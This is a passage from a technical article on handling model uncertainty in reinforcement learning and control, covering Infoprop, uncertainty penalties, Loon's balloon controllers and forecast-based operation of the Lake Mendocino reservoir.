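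| Total scatter in an ordinary rollout | 0.32 °C | 0.42 °C |
| Total scatter with Infoprop | 0.30 °C | 0.30 °C |

The remaining standard deviation shows how ambiguous the prediction is. With a perfect model, each draw would correspond to exactly one real outcome. Infoprop measures the ambiguity in bits, as the information lost by sampling from the model instead of the real system. If we round temperatures to 0.1 °C, the loss is about 2.0 bits per step in the first column and 3.1 in the second.

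A rollout ends when a single step loses too much information, which means the rollout has left the region of low disagreement, or when its total loss exceeds a budget. The program computes both limits from the information lost at each step in the real data. The single-step limit is the 99th percentile of these losses, and the budget is 100 times the 1st percentile. If the 1st percentile is 1 bit, the budget is 100 bits, and a rollout that loses 2 bits per step ends after 50 steps. Each state variable has its own limits, and the rollout ends as soon as it exceeds any of them.

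The researchers used these percentiles for every task without further tuning. On the simulated hopper, rollouts could run for up to 100 steps and still resemble real ones, whereas two earlier methods stopped after about 10. The resulting policies matched or beat those methods on several tasks. Better rollouts alone did not solve the simulated humanoid task, where training was unstable. The researchers suspect that the value networks overfitted.

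Infoprop assumes that the ensemble is unbiased wherever its members mostly agree. If they all made the same error, such as leaving out a sun term, the running total would barely rise. The same could happen with the latent models of *Biased Dreams*.

### From simulation to physical machines

The Aachen group has used Infoprop to race the Mini Wheelbot, a small, unstable unicycle robot that needs rapid motor control. After each round of driving, the program adds the new data to what it has already collected, refits the ensemble and trains the next policy on rollouts run in parallel on a computing cluster. Frauenknecht and colleagues report that after 11 minutes of real driving, the policy substantially outperformed a conventional controller that plans ahead with a nonlinear model.

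Repeated rounds of driving are a large advantage over learning from a fixed record. If a policy exploits an error in the model, the next round shows what really happens, and refitting the model can correct the error. In *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) use disagreement between networks to identify unreliable rollouts and exclude them from policy training, but they also reward the agent for exploring where the networks disagree.

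New data are costly if collecting them can break the robot. The group has therefore built two safety filters that check a policy's actions before the robot carries them out:

- Dyna-SAuR trains a second policy as the filter. It replaces an action with the nearest one from which long Infoprop rollouts avoid both failures and uncertain regions. The filter becomes less restrictive as new data enlarge the reliable region. It gives no strict guarantee, but it reduced failures about a hundredfold compared with methods that only limit the average number of failures.
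- UPSi plans ahead at every step. It checks whether a safe sequence of actions can follow the proposed one, using a calculated range of states that the system could reach, and changes the action if not. In training, a simplified version substantially reduced failures. Its calculation is rigorous, but only as reliable as the ensemble's uncertainty estimates.

*Offline Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) applied MOPO's penalty to ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Its method, first named RWM-O and later RWM-U, uses five prediction heads on one shared network and subtracts a multiple of the variance between their predictions from the reward. In long test rollouts, this variance rose along with the prediction error, but an error in the shared network could still affect all five heads alike without raising the variance.

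The data from the physical robot covered about an hour of walking, or 180,000 time steps, by a policy that was already competent and never fell. Training on this data alone gave reasonable results but was not fully stable, partly because the data lacked contact signals, such as when a foot touches the ground, which are needed to calculate rewards accurately. Adding simulated data with those signals made training more stable and the policies more reliable on the robot. The method therefore reduces the need for a physics simulator but did not remove it in this case.

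Engineers sometimes know where a simulator is wrong without having to estimate it. In 2022, Jonas Degrave and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a policy to control the magnetic coils of TCV, an experimental fusion device in Lausanne. They varied uncertain quantities, such as the plasma's electrical resistance, between training episodes. They also gave low rewards or ended the episode in regimes where they knew the simulator represented the physics poorly, so the policy learned to avoid those regimes. It then controlled the real plasma without further training. Ending the episode works much like MOReL's HALT state, except that experts define the region to avoid. This can protect against an error that every model in an ensemble shares, if the experts know about it.

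### Hard to predict is not the same as dangerous

All these methods use uncertainty as a sign that a prediction may be wrong. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, tested whether it can also be used as a sign of danger. In a simulated arena ten metres wide, a robot had to reach a goal among eight fixed and four moving obstacles. The robot measured distances with a laser scanner but could not observe the obstacles' motion directly.

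At each step, a planner compared 50 sequences of ten actions using a learned model. It chose the sequence with the lowest cost, which was the predicted distance to the goal plus $\lambda$ times a risk signal. Wang kept the model and planner the same and changed only the signal, running 200 episodes for each setting:

| Risk signal | Collisions, $\lambda$ = 0 | Collisions, $\lambda$ = 1 | Collisions, $\lambda$ = 5 |
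|---|---|---|---|
| Model uncertainty | 26% | 30% | 34% |
| Collision predictor trained on past episodes | 26% | 16% | 14% |
| Predicted time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| Distance to the nearest measured obstacle | 26% | 4% | 1% |

Penalizing uncertainty made the robot avoid places where the model was unsure, but these were not the places where it crashed. Across about 50,000 states, the correlation between uncertainty and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.11. It was 0.21 near fixed obstacles and −0.06 near moving ones. A moving obstacle's path is fairly easy to predict once the robot has detected it, so uncertainty near it is low. Uncertainty was often higher in open space, where the training data were sparse, so the penalty could push the robot from safe open space into a narrow gap between obstacles.

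There is stronger evidence that the penalty did not help than that it did harm. Wang does not report a significance test for the rise from 26% to 34%. If we treat the episodes as independent samples, the 95% interval for the change is from a fall of 1 percentage point to a rise of 17. Each setting used the same starting layouts, so a paired test could be more precise. In a separate comparison of four models, collision rates ranged from 12% to 38%, so the choice of model also had a large effect.

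The best alternative also had an easy task. A collision happens when the distance to an obstacle reaches zero, so a distance sensor measures the danger almost directly. Many hazards have no sensor that does this. The collision predictor is easier to transfer to other tasks, but training it requires enough recorded failures. Wang used about 50,000 labelled steps.

Wang proposes testing any risk signal on held-out, labelled data before using it. The test rejects a signal if the absolute value of its correlation with the bad outcome is below 0.3. A strongly negative correlation would therefore pass, so the engineer should also check the sign. For yes-or-no outcomes, the test uses the AUC, the chance that the signal is higher in a random failure than in a random safe case, and rejects anything below 0.65 (guessing gives 0.5). Model uncertainty failed with a correlation of 0.11 and an AUC of 0.60,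 while the collision predictor scored 0.97 and measured distance 1.00. After choosing a signal that passes, the engineer should use the smallest $\lambda$ that meets the safety target and keep checking the signal in operation.

Wang limits the claim to partly observed tasks in which a small change in action can cause sudden failure, and expects uncertainty penalties to work better in smooth, fully observed ones. The experiments used no camera images. All the results for risk signals come from one type of simulated navigation, and the ensemble had only three networks, so its measure of disagreement is noisy. Wang also put the penalty in a planner's objective, whereas MOPO uses one to train a policy.

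The result therefore does not contradict the case for MOPO. MOPO's penalty is meant to stop a policy from exploiting the model's errors, and it may not prevent a crash that the model predicts perfectly. A builder worried about both problems needs an uncertainty penalty for model errors and a separate penalty for danger, based on measurements or past failures.

### Choosing the weight or threshold

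The weight $\lambda$ converts uncertainty into reward, so its size depends on the units of both. The best value can also vary between datasets for the same method. *Challenges and Opportunities in Offline Reinforcement Learning from Visual Observations* (2022) used 10 for most datasets, but 3 for data from random actions and 8 for one mixed dataset.

Held-out data can give a starting point for choosing $\lambda$ or a threshold. Yu and colleagues advise a larger $\lambda$ if $u$ underestimates the true error and a smaller one if it overestimates it. Kidambi and colleagues set the threshold at the average disagreement over the record plus $\beta$ standard deviations. With an average of 0.15 °C, a standard deviation of 0.07 °C and $\beta = 5$, this gives the 0.5 °C in the example rollout. The average and standard deviation should also come from held-out data.

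The penalty weight and the rollout length should be chosen together. Lu and colleagues found that much longer rollouts with larger penalties typically did better than the short rollouts and small penalties in use at the time. NEUBAY also did better with long rollouts, but it used no penalty.

Li and colleagues show what bad choices look like on the simulated ANYmal:

| $\lambda$ | During training in the model | When tested on the true dynamics |
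|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | High predicted rewards from exploiting model errors | The robot collides with things or cannot walk |
| 1.0 | Rewards rise steadily and uncertainty stays under control | The robot walks well |
| 2.0 or more | The policy stays where uncertainty is low | The robot stands still or barely moves |

The first row shows that the worst policies can have the highest return predicted in the model, so that return is a poor basis for choosing $\lambda$. A better check is to run short, supervised trials in the real system, starting with a large $\lambda$ and lowering it gradually. If the penalty is large enough, the real return should on average be no lower than the penalized prediction. If it is clearly lower, $\lambda$ is too small or $u$ misses some of the error. If the policy hardly moves and its real return is far above the prediction, $\lambda$ can probably be lowered.

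Raising $\lambda$ does not help when all the networks share an error. The builder then has to add the missing effect to the model or, as the plasma engineers did, mark the unreliable region by hand.

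## A worked case: a balloon steered by imperfect wind forecasts

Loon, a project of Google's parent company Alphabet, combined most of these steps in one working system. Between 2011 and 2021 it flew balloons about 20 km above the ground to provide mobile internet. In 2019 a learned policy began steering them, using wind forecasts that Loon's engineers knew were poor.

### The task

The balloons drifted with the wind and could control only their height. A balloon sinks by pumping air into its envelope and rises by letting air out. Winds at different heights often blow in different directions, so a balloon can often change course by changing height. The policy had to keep the balloon within 50 km of a point on the ground, and engineers scored it by the share of time it did so.

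Pumping air in takes a lot of power, while releasing it takes almost none. At night the pump shares a battery with the communications equipment. Alexander, Alvidrez and colleagues (2021) write in *Loon Library*, the project's technical record, that crossing the full range of heights takes two to four hours, so a bad choice in the evening can limit the options until dawn. The policy also can't check every plan, because choosing among three actions (up, down or stay) every three minutes allows $3^{960}$ sequences over two days, as Loon's chief technology officer notes in *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020).

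### What Loon knew about the winds

Few instruments measure the wind at these heights, so forecasts there rest on sparse data. In *A comparison of Loon balloon observations and stratospheric reanalysis products*, Friedrich, McDonald and colleagues (2017) compared 70 Loon flights with four reanalyses, which reconstruct past weather from observations and a model. The average error was under 0.4 m/s, but the standard deviation of the east–west wind error was 2.5 to 3.5 m/s, growing towards the equator. Subtracting the average error would therefore have helped very little. Much of the error came from swings in the wind lasting a day or less, which the reanalyses smoothed out.

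Some errors last much longer. Friedrich and colleagues cite a study of three equatorial balloons that found errors of about 9 m/s persisting for more than ten days. The errors came from large atmospheric waves whose winds change over vertical distances too short for the reanalyses to resolve.

Loon steered its balloons mainly by ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast. Comparing that forecast with the balloons' own drift showed an average wind error of about 4.5 m/s at the start of the forecast and 7 m/s ten days ahead. A steady error of 4.5 m/s puts a balloon 50 km from its predicted position in about three hours, roughly the time the balloon may need to change height.

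### Putting the errors into training

Marc Bellemare and colleagues described the learned controller in *Nature* in 2020. Their simulator needed two sets of winds, one to give the policy as a forecast and one to move the balloon. If the two were the same, every forecast would be perfect, and simulated steering would look far better than real steering.

Loon used ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis, as the forecast because it is about as smooth as a real forecast. It then added random noise to create the "true" winds. The noise can't reproduce the winds of a particular day, but Alexander and colleagues say it makes the variability and errors of the simulated winds more realistic. The noise serves as a discrepancy term, and like the patterns in ECMWF's ensemble, it needs structure. Google's later open version of the simulator uses Simplex noise, a random pattern that varies smoothly in space and time.

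### Correcting the forecast in flight

A balloon measures the wind at its own height by tracking its drift. A Gaussian process then estimates how wrong the forecast is nearby. Suppose forecast errors have a standard deviation of 4 m/s, and the balloon finds that the eastward wind is 5 m/s stronger than predicted. If we ignore measurement noise, the correction at other heights depends only on how strongly the errors there correlate with the error at the balloon:

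| Height | Correlation | Correction (m/s) | Remaining standard deviation (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the balloon | 1 | +5.0 | 0 |
| 0.5 km away | 0.8 | +4.0 | 2.4 |
| 1.5 km away | 0.3 | +1.5 | 3.8 |
| 3 km away | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |

The correlations are invented, but the calculation is standard. The same thing happens with distance and time, so an old measurement gradually stops affecting the forecast. In Loon's tests, the correction reduced the error of the immediate forecast by more than 75%, which would reduce an error of 4.5 m/s to about 1.1 m/s.

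### Uncertainty as an input

StationSeeker, the controller that Loon's engineers had written by hand, used the remaining uncertainty to decide when to explore. It scored each height with a recent measurement by how useful the wind there was, and gave each unexplored height a score close to a fixed number $k$. The balloon therefore explored when the best wind it had found scored less than $k$.

In MOPO, by contrast, uncertainty can only lower an action's score. Moving a balloon to a height where the wind is unknown uses some power and takes a few hours, but it provides a measurement that improves later decisions. A penalty on uncertainty would discourage this even when the battery is full.

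The learned policy has no fixed rule to seek or avoid uncertain heights. It receives the corrected wind at a range of heights, the uncertainty of each and the balloon's condition, including its battery. Training determines how it responds to the uncertainty, so it can learn to visit an uncertain height at noon and avoid the same height before dawn. But it learns from simulated winds how large an error to expect for a given uncertainty, so it will misjudge the risk if real errors are typically twice as large as the simulated ones.

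Loon's network has no memory, unlike the policies that adapt within an episode. The Gaussian process partly makes up for this by storing recent measurements. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning*, later trained a network with memory, starting from the original controller's decisions. The new network did better than the original controller but worse than a fine-tuned version of it, so the results show no clear need for more memory.

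### The safety layer

A separate layer of ordinary software checked the policy's commands. A balloon can be lost if its battery runs out, it flies too low, or its internal pressure is too high or too low. The documentation of the Balloon Learning Environment, Google's open simulator, describes the layer as partial protection that can still fail in extreme conditions. In that simulator, the layer blocks the pump when the battery falls below 2.5% and allows it to run again at 5%.

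A balloon may be unable to turn back in time, so a threshold on its current state was not enough to keep it out of no-fly zones. Loon already used an ensemble for such hard-to-undo mistakes. A program called Oracle simulated many flights for each balloon, adding different noise to the forecast each time, and counted how many entered a no-fly zone. If the share was too high, another controller took over and steered the balloon to a place where its chance of entering a no-fly zone within 12 hours was below 10%.

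### The flights

In the first test, over Peru in July 2019, a balloon flown by a learned controller stayed closer to its target than a nearby one flown by StationSeeker. Two balloons are too few to prove much, so Loon flew a newer version of the learned controller, Perciatelli44, over the equatorial Pacific. The trial lasted 39 days and included nearly 3,000 hours of flight under Perciatelli44. Candido reports that it kept balloons in range more often than StationSeeker while using less power. StationSeeker tended to head straight for the target and overshoot, while Perciatelli44 moved less and steered to stay inside the circle.

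According to averages that AI Business quotes from the *Nature* paper, the learned controller was in range 55.1% of the time and StationSeeker 40.5%, a difference of 3.5 hours a day. These figures should not be taken as results of the Pacific trial, for which Candido gives no percentages.

Loon had chosen a place where StationSeeker was known to do very well, so the comparison was demanding. It was also a favourable place to fly. In *Autonomous balloons take flight with AI*, the physicist Scott Osprey points out that disturbances from higher latitudes reached the tropics during the trial and probably helped by making the winds more varied. He suspects the learned policy might do less well elsewhere. The trial is good evidence that a policy trained on noisy simulated winds can work in real ones. It doesn't show how much the uncertainty input contributed, because StationSeeker also used the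 uncertainty and differed from the learned policy in almost every other way.

Loon moved the learned controller into regular service, but the project closed in 2021.

### Replanning against a learned policy

Loon had also tried planning by searching through possible sequences of moves. The search treated the forecast as certain, and Alexander and colleagues report that it chose routes that small changes in the wind could ruin. *Resource-Constrained Station-Keeping for Helium Balloons using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) repeats a common argument against such planners, that the wind's uncertainty has no simple formula and searching over its consequences takes too much computing.

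Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues tested that argument in *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control* (2025). They used the open simulator that Greaves and Castro had released alongside Perciatelli44 in *The Balloon Learning Environment* (2022). The simulator generates forecasts with a neural network trained on past weather, then adds noise to them to produce the winds that move the balloon.

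The planner repeats four steps:

1. It corrects the forecast with the balloon's recent measurements, using the same kind of Gaussian process as Loon.
2. It simulates about a hundred rough plans for the next 12 hours and keeps the one with the lowest cost. The cost is the squared distance from the target, plus a charge for a low battery.
3. It improves that plan with up to 100 small adjustments, each in the direction that lowers the cost fastest.
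4. It carries out the first 72 minutes of the plan and starts again.

Pasetsky and colleagues ran both controllers on the same 10,000 simulated flights of two days each:

| | Planner | Perciatelli44 |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 39.4% | 31.8% |
| Power safety violations per flight | 8.7 | 22.1 |
| Computing time per three-minute step | 0.131 s | 0.0011 s |

The planner's time in range was 24% higher, or 1.8 hours a day. It needed about 120 times as much computing during the flight, but that still comes to only about three seconds per new plan. It also needed no training, whereas Perciatelli44 had trained for 40 days on Loon's own simulator. (Both percentages are far from the 55.1% in the *Nature* paper, because the winds and the simulator differ.)

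Further fine-tuning in the open simulator improves Perciatelli44, and the best published figure for the fine-tuned version is about 38%. Pasetsky and colleagues did not have this version to test, but they estimate that their best planner would beat it by a smaller margin, 5–10%, again as a relative gain.

The planner still beat the released controller when it used a crude model in which the pump works at a fixed rate and the balloon's temperature and battery never change, and when it started from a single random plan. It did worse than the controller only when it planned 90 minutes ahead or waited nearly ten hours between plans. Planning 24 hours ahead worked less well than planning 12 hours ahead.

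Pasetsky and colleagues also compared four models of the wind, using 1,000 flights for each:

| Wind model | What the planner assumes until the next plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full forecast | Winds vary with place and time as predicted | Beat Perciatelli44 |
| Column | The forecast winds above and below the balloon stay as they are now | Beat Perciatelli44 |
| Corrected column | The same, with the Gaussian process correction | Beat the full forecast |
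| Half corrected column, half full forecast | An equal mixture of the two | Slightly better than the corrected column |

The corrected column was more useful than a forecast of the next 12 hours, even though it contains no information about how the wind will change. Correcting the current error therefore mattered more than predicting the change. Perciatelli44 received the same corrected column, so better wind data does not explain why the planner outperformed it.

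### Feedback in place of stated uncertainty

The planner never uses the Gaussian process's uncertainty. It treats the corrected winds as exact and relies on replanning to make up for the remaining errors. A rough calculation with Loon's measured errors shows why this can work. Over 72 minutes, a wind error of 4.5 m/s puts a balloon 19 km from its predicted position, while the 1.1 m/s error left after correction puts it only 5 km away. Both distances are well inside the 50 km circle. Over ten hours without a new plan, the 4.5 m/s error would put the balloon about 160 km away.

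If this explanation is right, the method should also fail when the errors are large enough. Pasetsky and colleagues multiplied the simulator's noise and ran 100 flights at each level. At about three times the usual noise, the planner did no better than Perciatelli44, and with more noise it did worse. At three times Loon's average error, an uncorrected balloon would drift 58 km between plans, more than the radius of the circle. This match is only approximate, because the simulator's noise may not equal Loon's errors. Perciatelli44's advantage in strong noise is weak evidence that giving a policy the uncertainty as an input helps. Pasetsky and colleagues suggest that the advantage may instead come from the program capping very high wind speeds before they reach the network.

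The planner's overall lead also doesn't show that stated uncertainty is useless, because the two controllers differ in how they choose actions as well as in whether they use the uncertainty. Perciatelli44 may have had too little training, or its network may be unable to represent good long plans, and the experiments can't separate these explanations. A fairer test, which Pasetsky and colleagues propose as future work, would add the uncertainty to the planner's cost function and leave everything else the same.

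Replanning works here because the balloon measures its errors within minutes and a short time outside the circle does no lasting harm. Near forbidden airspace, replanning would be a poor substitute for an explicit estimate of uncertainty. Frequent replanning also does not make every planner safe. A second planner, which averages over 512 random plans instead of adjusting one, matched Perciatelli44's time in range but lost 92 of 1,000 balloons to excess pressure.

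Simulation alone cannot show whether the planner would beat Perciatelli44 in the real stratosphere. Loon used its tree search for years, but that search too treated the winds as known, which often caused problems where balloons had to navigate precisely. Pasetsky's planner may avoid such problems because it optimizes better, or only because the simulated winds are easier. The simulator's noise is smooth, which suits a Gaussian process. But in the thin equatorial waves that Friedrich and colleagues mention, the forecast error can change sign a short way above the balloon, so extending a correction upward from the balloon's height could make the forecast worse.

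*Loon Stratospheric Sensor Data* (Rhodes and Candido, 2021) contains data from all 2,131 Loon flights. Anyone can use it to check whether the simulated errors resemble the real ones and whether the Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates are accurate. The data can't show how another controller would have performed, because nobody measured the winds at heights the balloon didn't visit.

### What a forecast ensemble could add

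The Gaussian process gives one corrected wind and an error range for each height. An ensemble gives several complete wind fields, which matters when the best action differs between them. Suppose a balloon is directly above its target and has two heights to choose from. At the first, half the ensemble members predict a wind of 5 m/s to the east and half predict 5 m/s to the west. At the second, every member predicts 2 m/s to the east.

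| | First height | Second height |
|---|---|---|
| Average wind | 0 | 2 m/s |
| Time in range over 12 hours, using the average wind | 100% | 58% |
| Time in range over 12 hours, averaged over the members | 23% | 58% |

A planner that uses the average wind picks the first height and predicts that the balloon will hover, although no member of the ensemble forecasts that. Replanning would reveal the mistake after 72 minutes, when the balloon is 22 km away. If the second height is at the other end of the range and the winds in between are no better, the move takes at least two more hours, and the balloon leaves the circle before it reaches that height. The ensemble would help most in decisions like this one, where a correction comes too late, and least where the balloon can change course quickly.

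Loon came close to this in two ways. Oracle simulated an ensemble of flights to estimate the chance of reaching a service area or entering a no-fly zone, but it made the ensemble by adding different random noise to one forecast, not from 50 runs of a weather model. Loon also used an analog ensemble, which finds past forecasts similar to today's and uses what happened after them. This reduced errors by up to 12% for wind speed and 20% for direction, with larger gains at longer range. In *Improving Wind Forecasts in the Lower Stratosphere by Distilling an Analog Ensemble*, Candido, Singh and Delle Monache trained a neural network to reproduce the analog ensemble's result almost instantly. Their aim was a better forecast, and a lower average error does not show how much a controller would gain from the full range of outcomes.

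Computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle. Even if simulating each plan under 50 members took 50 times as long, a new plan would take about two and a half minutes, and the balloon needs one only every 72 minutes. Reliability is a harder problem, because ECMWF's ensemble had too little spread in the tropics when Leutbecher examined it in 2009. If all the members miss the same equatorial wave, they will forecast similar wrong winds. The planner would still need the balloon's own wind measurements to correct errors the members share and to give more weight to the members that match those measurements.

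## Choosing the cautious action when forecasts disagree

A balloon planner can score each plan under 50 wind forecasts and fly the one with the best average score. Many operators only have to decide whether to pay for protection against one harm. For them, the most useful number from an ensemble of forecasts is the share in which that harm occurs.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose protection costs $C$ and prevents a loss $L$ that would otherwise occur with probability $p$. Doing nothing loses $pL$ on average, so protection is worth its price when

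$$p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

Meteorologists have used this cost-loss rule since at least the 1950s. With a cost of 20 and a loss of 100, the threshold is 20%. If 8 of 50 members show the harm, the forecast probability is 16%. Doing nothing then costs 16 on average and protecting costs 20, so the operator should do nothing. But suppose the operator looks up past cases in which the ensemble gave 16%, and the harm followed in 25% of them. Doing nothing now costs 25 on average, and the operator should protect. (If protection had cost only 5, it would have been worth buying at either probability, so recalibration matters most near the threshold.)

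The loss in the formula is only the part that protection would prevent. If sandbags would prevent 60 of the 100, the threshold rises to 20/60, or 33%.

This rule is awkward to use with small ensembles. Five models can estimate a probability only in steps of 20%. If the true probability of harm is 25%, then in 24% of cases none of the five will predict it, so their agreement that no harm will occur is weak evidence that the probability is below 20%.

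### Partial protection, waiting and backup controllers

Most systems offer more than one way to be careful. For example, an operator can buy part of the protection. If half of it costs 10 and prevents a loss of 50, it is never the best choice on average. At a 16% chance of loss, its expected cost is 18, compared with 16 for doing nothing and 20 for full protection. Partial protection can be worth buying when the first part prevents most of the loss. If the first 10 spent prevents 80 of the loss and the second 10 prevents the other 20, the first part is worth buying above a 12.5% chance of loss and the second above 50%, so at 16% the operator should buy only the first part.

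We can also calculate the value of waiting for the next forecast. Suppose today's recalibrated probability is 25%, and tomorrow's forecast has a one-in-three chance of raising it to 65% and a two-in-three chance of lowering it to 5%. An operator who waits will protect only if the probability rises. If protection still costs 20 tomorrow, waiting leads to a cost of 20 a third of the time and an expected loss of 5 otherwise, which averages 10.

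| Situation tomorrow | Average cost of protecting today | Average cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Protection still costs 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Protection costs 50 | 20 | 20 |
| It is too late to protect | 20 | 25 |
| It is too late to protect, but the operator can cancel today's protection for a refund of 15 | 13.3 | 25 |

The last row shows the value of reversibility. With a full refund, protecting today would cost 10, the same as waiting in the first row, because both let the operator decide using tomorrow's information. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that, because an irreversible step gives up this chance, it needs a higher average payoff than a reversible one to be justified, even for somebody who doesn't mind risk.

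Waiting has no value if the next forecast will hardly differ from the current one. An engineer can use an archive of successive forecasts for the same day to estimate how much forecasts tend to change. The harm might also occur before the next forecast arrives, and in the first row an extra 10% chance of that would cancel the advantage of waiting.

When the policy itself is in doubt, a simple backup controller can take over. Lui Sha described the design in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). In one of his examples, the Boeing 777, a second controller based on the older 747's control laws backs up a more sophisticated one.

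The policy has to hand control to the backup while the backup can still keep the system within its limits. Suppose a house must stay above 16 °C, its floor heating takes two hours to have any effect, and the rooms cool by up to 0.5 °C an hour. A backup thermostat then has to take over at 17 °C. If the real cooling could be 0.3 °C an hour faster than the model predicts, it has to take over at 17.6 °C. Model error still matters, but only over those two hours instead of the policy's whole planning horizon. The backup should also work without the forecast that caused the doubt.

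In some systems, doing nothing is dangerous. A robot that stands still is usually safe, but a balloon that holds its height keeps drifting, and a car that stops in a motorway lane may cause a crash. A builder can check for this danger by working out what would happen if the controller sent no commands until the next forecast, or until a person arrived. Reservoir operators can do harm whether they keep water or release it, because keeping it may add to a flood and releasing it leaves less for a drought.

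### A reservoir run on forecasts

Lake Mendocino, in northern California, supplies water and protects towns along the Russian River from floods. The US Army Corps of Engineers owns its dam and decides the flood releases, while a local agency, Sonoma Water, controls releases when the lake is lower. For decades the Corps followed a guide curve, which set a fixed maximum storage for each day of the year. In midwinter the limit was 68,400 acre-feet (an acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres), although the lake can hold 116,500 before water runs over the spillway. Operators had to release any water above the limit as quickly as feasible, even when no rain was forecast.

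Much of the region's rain comes from a few atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air that forecasters can often see developing over the Pacific days ahead. Jasperse, Ralph and colleagues (2020), in *Lake Mendocino Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Final Viability Assessment*, compared several rules that use such forecasts. The most ambitious rule starts with a 15-day ensemble of inflow forecasts and projects the lake's storage under each one, assuming no releases. For each day ahead, a program calculates the share of forecasts in which the lake exceeds 111,000 acre-feet, its summer limit. If that share exceeds the day's risk tolerance, the program calculates a release that brings it down to the tolerance.

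Here is an example with 61 members and invented numbers:

| Days ahead | Members above the limit | Members allowed above it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 9 | 6 |
| 14 | 15 | 18 |

Only day 7 exceeds the tolerance. Suppose the member with the seventh-highest storage that day has the lake 6,000 acre-feet above the limit. Releasing 6,000 acre-feet over the week, or about 430 cubic feet per second, lowers the lake to the limit in that member and leaves six members above it. The program repeats the calculation with the next forecast, so operators can still revise the later releases. They also have to follow limits on the river's flow downstream and on how quickly it changes, because sudden changes can strand young salmon.

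The tolerance is looser for day 14 than for day 7 because there is more time to get better forecasts and make a later release. Waiting can help for the same reason.

Delaney, Mendoza and colleagues, in *Ensemble Flow Forecasts for Risk Based Reservoir Operations of Lake Mendocino*, simulated the flood of February 1986, the largest in their 26-year record. Under the ensemble rule, seven days of early releases took the lake below its guide curve before the storm. Slides by the same team, *Ensemble Streamflow Predictions for Risk Based Reservoir Operations of Lake Mendocino* (2019), give the rule's release for 8 February as 1,940 cubic feet per second. Under the old rule, the lake overflowed its spillway, which prolonged minor flooding downstream. The old rule then drained the lake back to the guide curve, while the ensemble rule kept the water because the forecast was dry.

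### Choosing the risk tolerance

By the cost-loss rule, the tolerance would be the value of the released water divided by the damage it prevents. Delaney, Hartman and colleagues, in *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Using Ensemble Streamflow Predictions for a Multi-Purpose Reservoir*, fitted it to history instead. They simulated 1,772 candidate tolerance curves over 1985–2010 and scored each by

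$$J = (S + Q) \times \text{NoSpill}.$$

$S$ and $Q$ both range from 0 to 1. $S$ rises with the water stored on 10 May, when the flood season ends, and $Q$ is higher when less floodwater passes the town of Hopland. NoSpill is 1 if the spillway never overflows and 0 if it overflows even once, so a single spill in 26 years reduced a curve's score to zero. The researchers chose this rule because operators had told them of a strong aversion to spills.

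They also fitted curves to five different sets of 16 years and tested each on the remaining ten. Four of the sets included the 1986 flood, and their curves caused no spill in the test years. For the fifth set, the flood fell in the test years. Its best curve scored 0.90 for stored water in training, compared with about 0.7 for the others, but caused a spill in testing. The curve the researchers chose did well in most of the trials, but they call it "likely overfitted" because the record contains so few extreme storms.

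The ensemble members also shared a tendency to predict too little water from December to March. The real inflow was too often near or above the highest forecasts, especially one to six days ahead. Fitting the tolerance to real inflows probably corrects some of this error, because a curve that relied too heavily on the low forecasts would have caused a spill in the simulation. But the fit can correct only for errors like those in the record, and a new forecast model would need a new fit.

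### The water saved

Jasperse and colleagues simulated the rules over 1985–2017 and added eight larger storms, made by scaling up four historical ones. The table gives changes from the old rule:

| Rule | Median storage on 10 May | Size of a once-in-100-years spill | Size of a once-in-500-years spill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble rule | +27% | −61% | −28% |
| Ensemble rule, with storage capped at 80,050 acre-feet in midwinter | +15% | −79% | −55% |
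| The same cap, with refilling from mid-February | +20% | −80% | −56% |
| Single five-day forecast | +18% | −61% | −30% |

The cap gives up some water but reduces the rarest spills much more, because it limits how full the lake can be when a storm arrives. The last column is the least certain because the researchers scaled up the forecasts along with the storms, which assumes that forecasts of an unprecedented storm would be about as good as those of the four real ones.

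The Corps tried the capped ensemble rule in the winters of 2018–19 and 2019–20. In February 2019 forecasts failed to predict that an atmospheric river would stall over the basin, so operators had less warning than usual. They managed the lake safely, but it ended that wet winter with no more water than it would have had under the old rule. The next winter was the third driest in 127 years, and the new rule left the lake with 19% more water than the old rule would have, a gain of over 11,000 acre-feet.

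The total gain from 2017 to March 2026 was about 54,500 acre-feet, according to *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations*, a status page from CW3E, the research centre that helped lead the project. In April 2026 the lake held 84,000 acre-feet. A water official quoted in The Ukiah Daily Journal's *Less rain, more storage* (2026) said it would have held less than 68,000 without forecasts.

### The operators and the rules in 2026

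In the trials, the program only recommended releases. A Corps engineer could follow the old rule, the program or neither, and could simulate a release's effect downstream before deciding. Jasperse and colleagues write that the engineer is "not strictly bound" by the guidance. The operators would regard any spill as a failure, although the dam's design allows for one in storms rarer than about once in 50 years. After the surprise of February 2019, the Corps was reluctant to add earlier refilling to the next winter's trial, even though simulations favoured it.

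In October 2025 the Corps made the use of forecasts permanent. Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *New forecast-informed decision-making tool implemented at Coyote Valley Dam and Lake Mendocino* (2025) calls this the first change to the flood-control schedules in the dam's 66 years. The revised manual lets the Corps store up to 11,650 acre-feet above the old limit, at its discretion.

The manual relies on a simpler forecast than the trials did. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Coyote Valley Dam-Lake Mendocino Water Control Manual Update* (2025), a notice about the draft environmental assessment, bases the extra storage on single streamflow forecasts for the next five days. The Western States Water Council (2025) also describes the completed manual as using five-day forecasts, and adds that rain forecasts are still too poor for this approach in many western states. Sonoma Water still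 runs the ensemble program daily as an aid.

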